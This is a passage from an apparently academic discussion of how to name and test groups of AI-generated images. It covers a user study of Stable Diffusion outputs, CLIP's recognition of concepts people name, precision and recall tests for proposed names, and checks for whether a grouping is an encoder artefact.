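Viewers bring their own vocabulary and expectations to a set of images. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people from a university 100 images made by Stable Diffusion XL, one for each of 100 occupations. Participants could arrange the images on a large touch table, and they used a diagram on a laptop to list similarities and differences other than the occupations. The researchers merged the 698 entries into 343 concepts. Then 146 online workers checked which concepts were visible in each image.

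About 60% of the concepts came from only one participant, and no concept appeared on everyone's list. The most common were "male" (15 participants), "female" (14) and "headwear" (12). The participants described a whole collection, so they had more to choose from than someone naming a single group. Even so, two people looking at the same images may choose different words.

Some of the study's results suggest that people prefer familiar descriptions, although it wasn't designed to test this. Participants often wrote down concepts such as "healthcare" and "farm", even though the researchers had asked them to ignore the occupations. Eleven of the concepts they wrote down, including "tattoos" and "siren", appeared in none of the images. Eschner and colleagues suggest that participants entered things they expected to see.

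People also grouped images without naming what they shared. Thirteen participants arranged the images on the table so that at least one concept stood out, but six of them had not listed any of the concepts that stood out in their own arrangement. Five participants kept the images with pipes together, but none of them listed pipes. The researchers inferred these groups from the positions of the images, so the five may have been sorting by something related, such as industrial work.

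### What CLIP recognises of people's concepts

Eschner and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could match the participants' concepts to the images. For each concept, they compared the CLIP similarities of images that showed it with those of images that didn't. They counted CLIP as tracking the concept if the rank-based effect size was at least 0.3, which they call moderate. CLIP tracked a median of 20.3% of each participant's concepts, ranging from 4.7% to 61.5%. It tracked 15 of the 24 concepts that at least five participants listed.

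The median makes CLIP look worse than it is. The effect size depends on how many images show the concept, and many of the rarer concepts were objects that appeared in only one image, such as a walkie-talkie. If only one of the 100 images shows a concept, the effect size is 0.17 even when CLIP ranks that image first. With three images, a perfect ranking gives 0.29, so no concept in three or fewer images could pass. The test also used a small, early version of CLIP, and newer encoders would probably do better.

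These rare objects have less effect on the result for the 24 popular concepts, but CLIP still missed nine of those concepts. VisDiff's CLIP ranking could therefore put a name near the bottom even if most people would accept it.

CLIP can group images that it cannot match to the right word. Images with pipes formed a clear cluster in a two-dimensional map of CLIP's image embeddings, but they were not reliably more similar to the word "pipes" than other images were. Unless only two or three images showed pipes, this means the image encoder had captured something that the text encoder did not link to the word.

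### When two captioning models agree

Researchers sometimes use agreement between language models as evidence for a name. Choi and Lim named each of their features by showing GPT-4o its five top images, with everything but the relevant areas masked. To check the names, they gave another model, LLaVA-NeXT, the same prompt. The two models' names had an average cosine similarity of 0.754 in CLIP's text embeddings and 0.862 in a text encoder from OpenAI. Choi and Lim call this strong agreement, but high values on these scales don't always mean that two names are alike:

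| Name from GPT-4o | Name from LLaVA-NeXT | Similarity, OpenAI | Similarity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| red rooster | rooster | 0.93 | 0.81 |

"Textured" also describes bark, gravel and orange peel, yet its similarity to "knitted fringe" is 0.81. "Vehicles" and "convertible cars" score above the OpenAI average, although most vehicles are not convertibles. The paper does not report how similar the names of randomly paired features are, which readers would need to know to interpret the averages.

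Even identical names would show only that both models described the same five images the same way. A feature can be active in thousands of images, and the top five may all show red roosters while the rest show various red things. Both models may also share a bias, such as naming the object and ignoring the lighting. Neither model was given images outside the group, so the name may fit those just as well.

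Choi and Lim separately tested their features on annotated photographs of objects, textures, actions and more. This is better evidence about the features, but it doesn't test the generated names, because Choi and Lim picked the feature that best matched each existing label.

### Testing a name

A name that is too broad can still have high recall, so a test also needs to measure precision, the share of images fitting the name that belong to the group. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the group is the three pets, "pet" scores 100% on both measures, while "animal" has 100% recall but 50% precision, and "dog" has 100% precision but 67% recall.

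For a modified generator, a test could go as follows:

1. State which images change and how, for example "kitchens become lamplit".
2. Apply the group's membership rule to held-out images, and sample some images from inside the group and some from outside.
3. Ask people who don't know which images belong to the group whether each one fits the name.
4. Compute precision and recall.
5. Have someone who has seen only the name write new prompts that should trigger the change, and similar prompts that shouldn't.
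6. Generate paired images for both sets of prompts. Compare their change scores and the share of images that join the group.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out images belong to a group, and viewers have proposed three names:

| Name | Group images that fit (of 100) | Other images that fit (of 900) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scene | 80 | 360 | 80% | 18% | 0.30 |
| Street at night | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
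| Tram at night | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

"Outdoor scene" fits 440 images, but only 80 of them are in the group, so its precision is 80/440, or 18%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only if both are high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 measures, and F1 was one of five that reliably scored a correct name higher than versions that were too narrow or too broad.

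A viewer who saw only the group would probably accept "outdoor scene", because it fits four out of five of those images. A balanced sample would also overstate the name's precision. If someone checked the 100 group images and only 100 of the others, about 40 of those others would fit, and precision would seem to be 80/120, or 67%. Each sampled outside image has to count nine times to correct for this. AUROC, which VisDiff uses for ranking, would be 0.70 for this name regardless of how rare the group is.

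We can test whether a name predicts the change by generating images from new prompts. If the new images behave like the held-out ones, about 18% of outdoor scenes will fall in the group, compared with 4% of indoor scenes. The outdoor images will probably change more on average, and with enough images the difference will be statistically significant. This still doesn't justify the name "outdoor scenes", because more than four fifths of outdoor images will fall outside the group. For "street at night", about 70% of matching images should fall in the group, compared with 3% of other images.

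The new prompts should describe the situation in which the change occurs, not its result. If the modification makes kitchens lamplit, both models will produce lamplight for the prompt "a lamplit kitchen", and the difference between them will largely disappear. The prompt "a kitchen" doesn't specify the light, so the difference can still appear. This is why the name in step 1 has two parts, the situation and the result. A name that gives only one of them may fail the test even if it is right.

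### Artefact of the encoder or missing word

If every proposed name fails, the group may be an artefact of the encoder, and a different encoder might not have produced it. In Mahner and colleagues' study, people could make little sense of most dimensions that were specific to one network, and RDX found groups that one encoder forms and another doesn't.

The other view is that unnamed groups are real patterns that people have no word for. The maple example supports this view, since most viewers cannot name a species that botanists can. So does the fact that some participants grouped images without writing down why.

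On either view, if a group becomes more common on held-out images, the images themselves must differ, because an encoder always gives the same embedding for the same image. The grouping could still be an artefact if the encoder places images close together that have nothing else in common.

Testing the group with another encoder helps to settle this. Its members should still be closer to each other than random images are, and a membership rule based on the new embeddings should show the same change in frequency. If the group fails, aligning the encoders is worthwhile before rejecting it. Kondapaneni and colleagues use a linear transformation that makes one encoder's embeddings as similar as possible to the other's. After alignment, a group of trees in autumn colours no longer stood out in the maple comparison, because both versions of CLIP could represent it but one had given it less weight.

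Agreement between encoders is not conclusive either. Mahner and colleagues scored how consistently dimensions recur across networks, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Trained networks averaged 0.196 among themselves, and networks with random weights averaged 0.223. Networks can therefore agree without having learned anything, because of their design or simple properties of the images.

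The second kind of evidence comes from people, who can show without words whether they see what a group shares, for instance by finding intruders or by predicting which new images belong. Together, the two tests separate the main possibilities:

| Group holds up in other encoders | People can sort new images | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A visible regularity without a common word |
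| Yes | No | A real change that viewers don't notice |
| No | Yes | A visible property that few encoders capture |
| No | No | An artefact of the encoder's grouping |

These tests should include specialist viewers where possible, because a group that students cannot sort may be obvious to a photographer or a botanist.

Editing images can then identify the property. If someone suspects a faint noise pattern, they can add it to base-model images that are not in the group and apply the membership rule again. If most of the edited images join, while images with a different pattern of the same strength do not, the noise is enough to explain membership. The same test works for a tint, a blur or a shift in layout, and it gives an exact description of the property even if there is no ordinary word for it.
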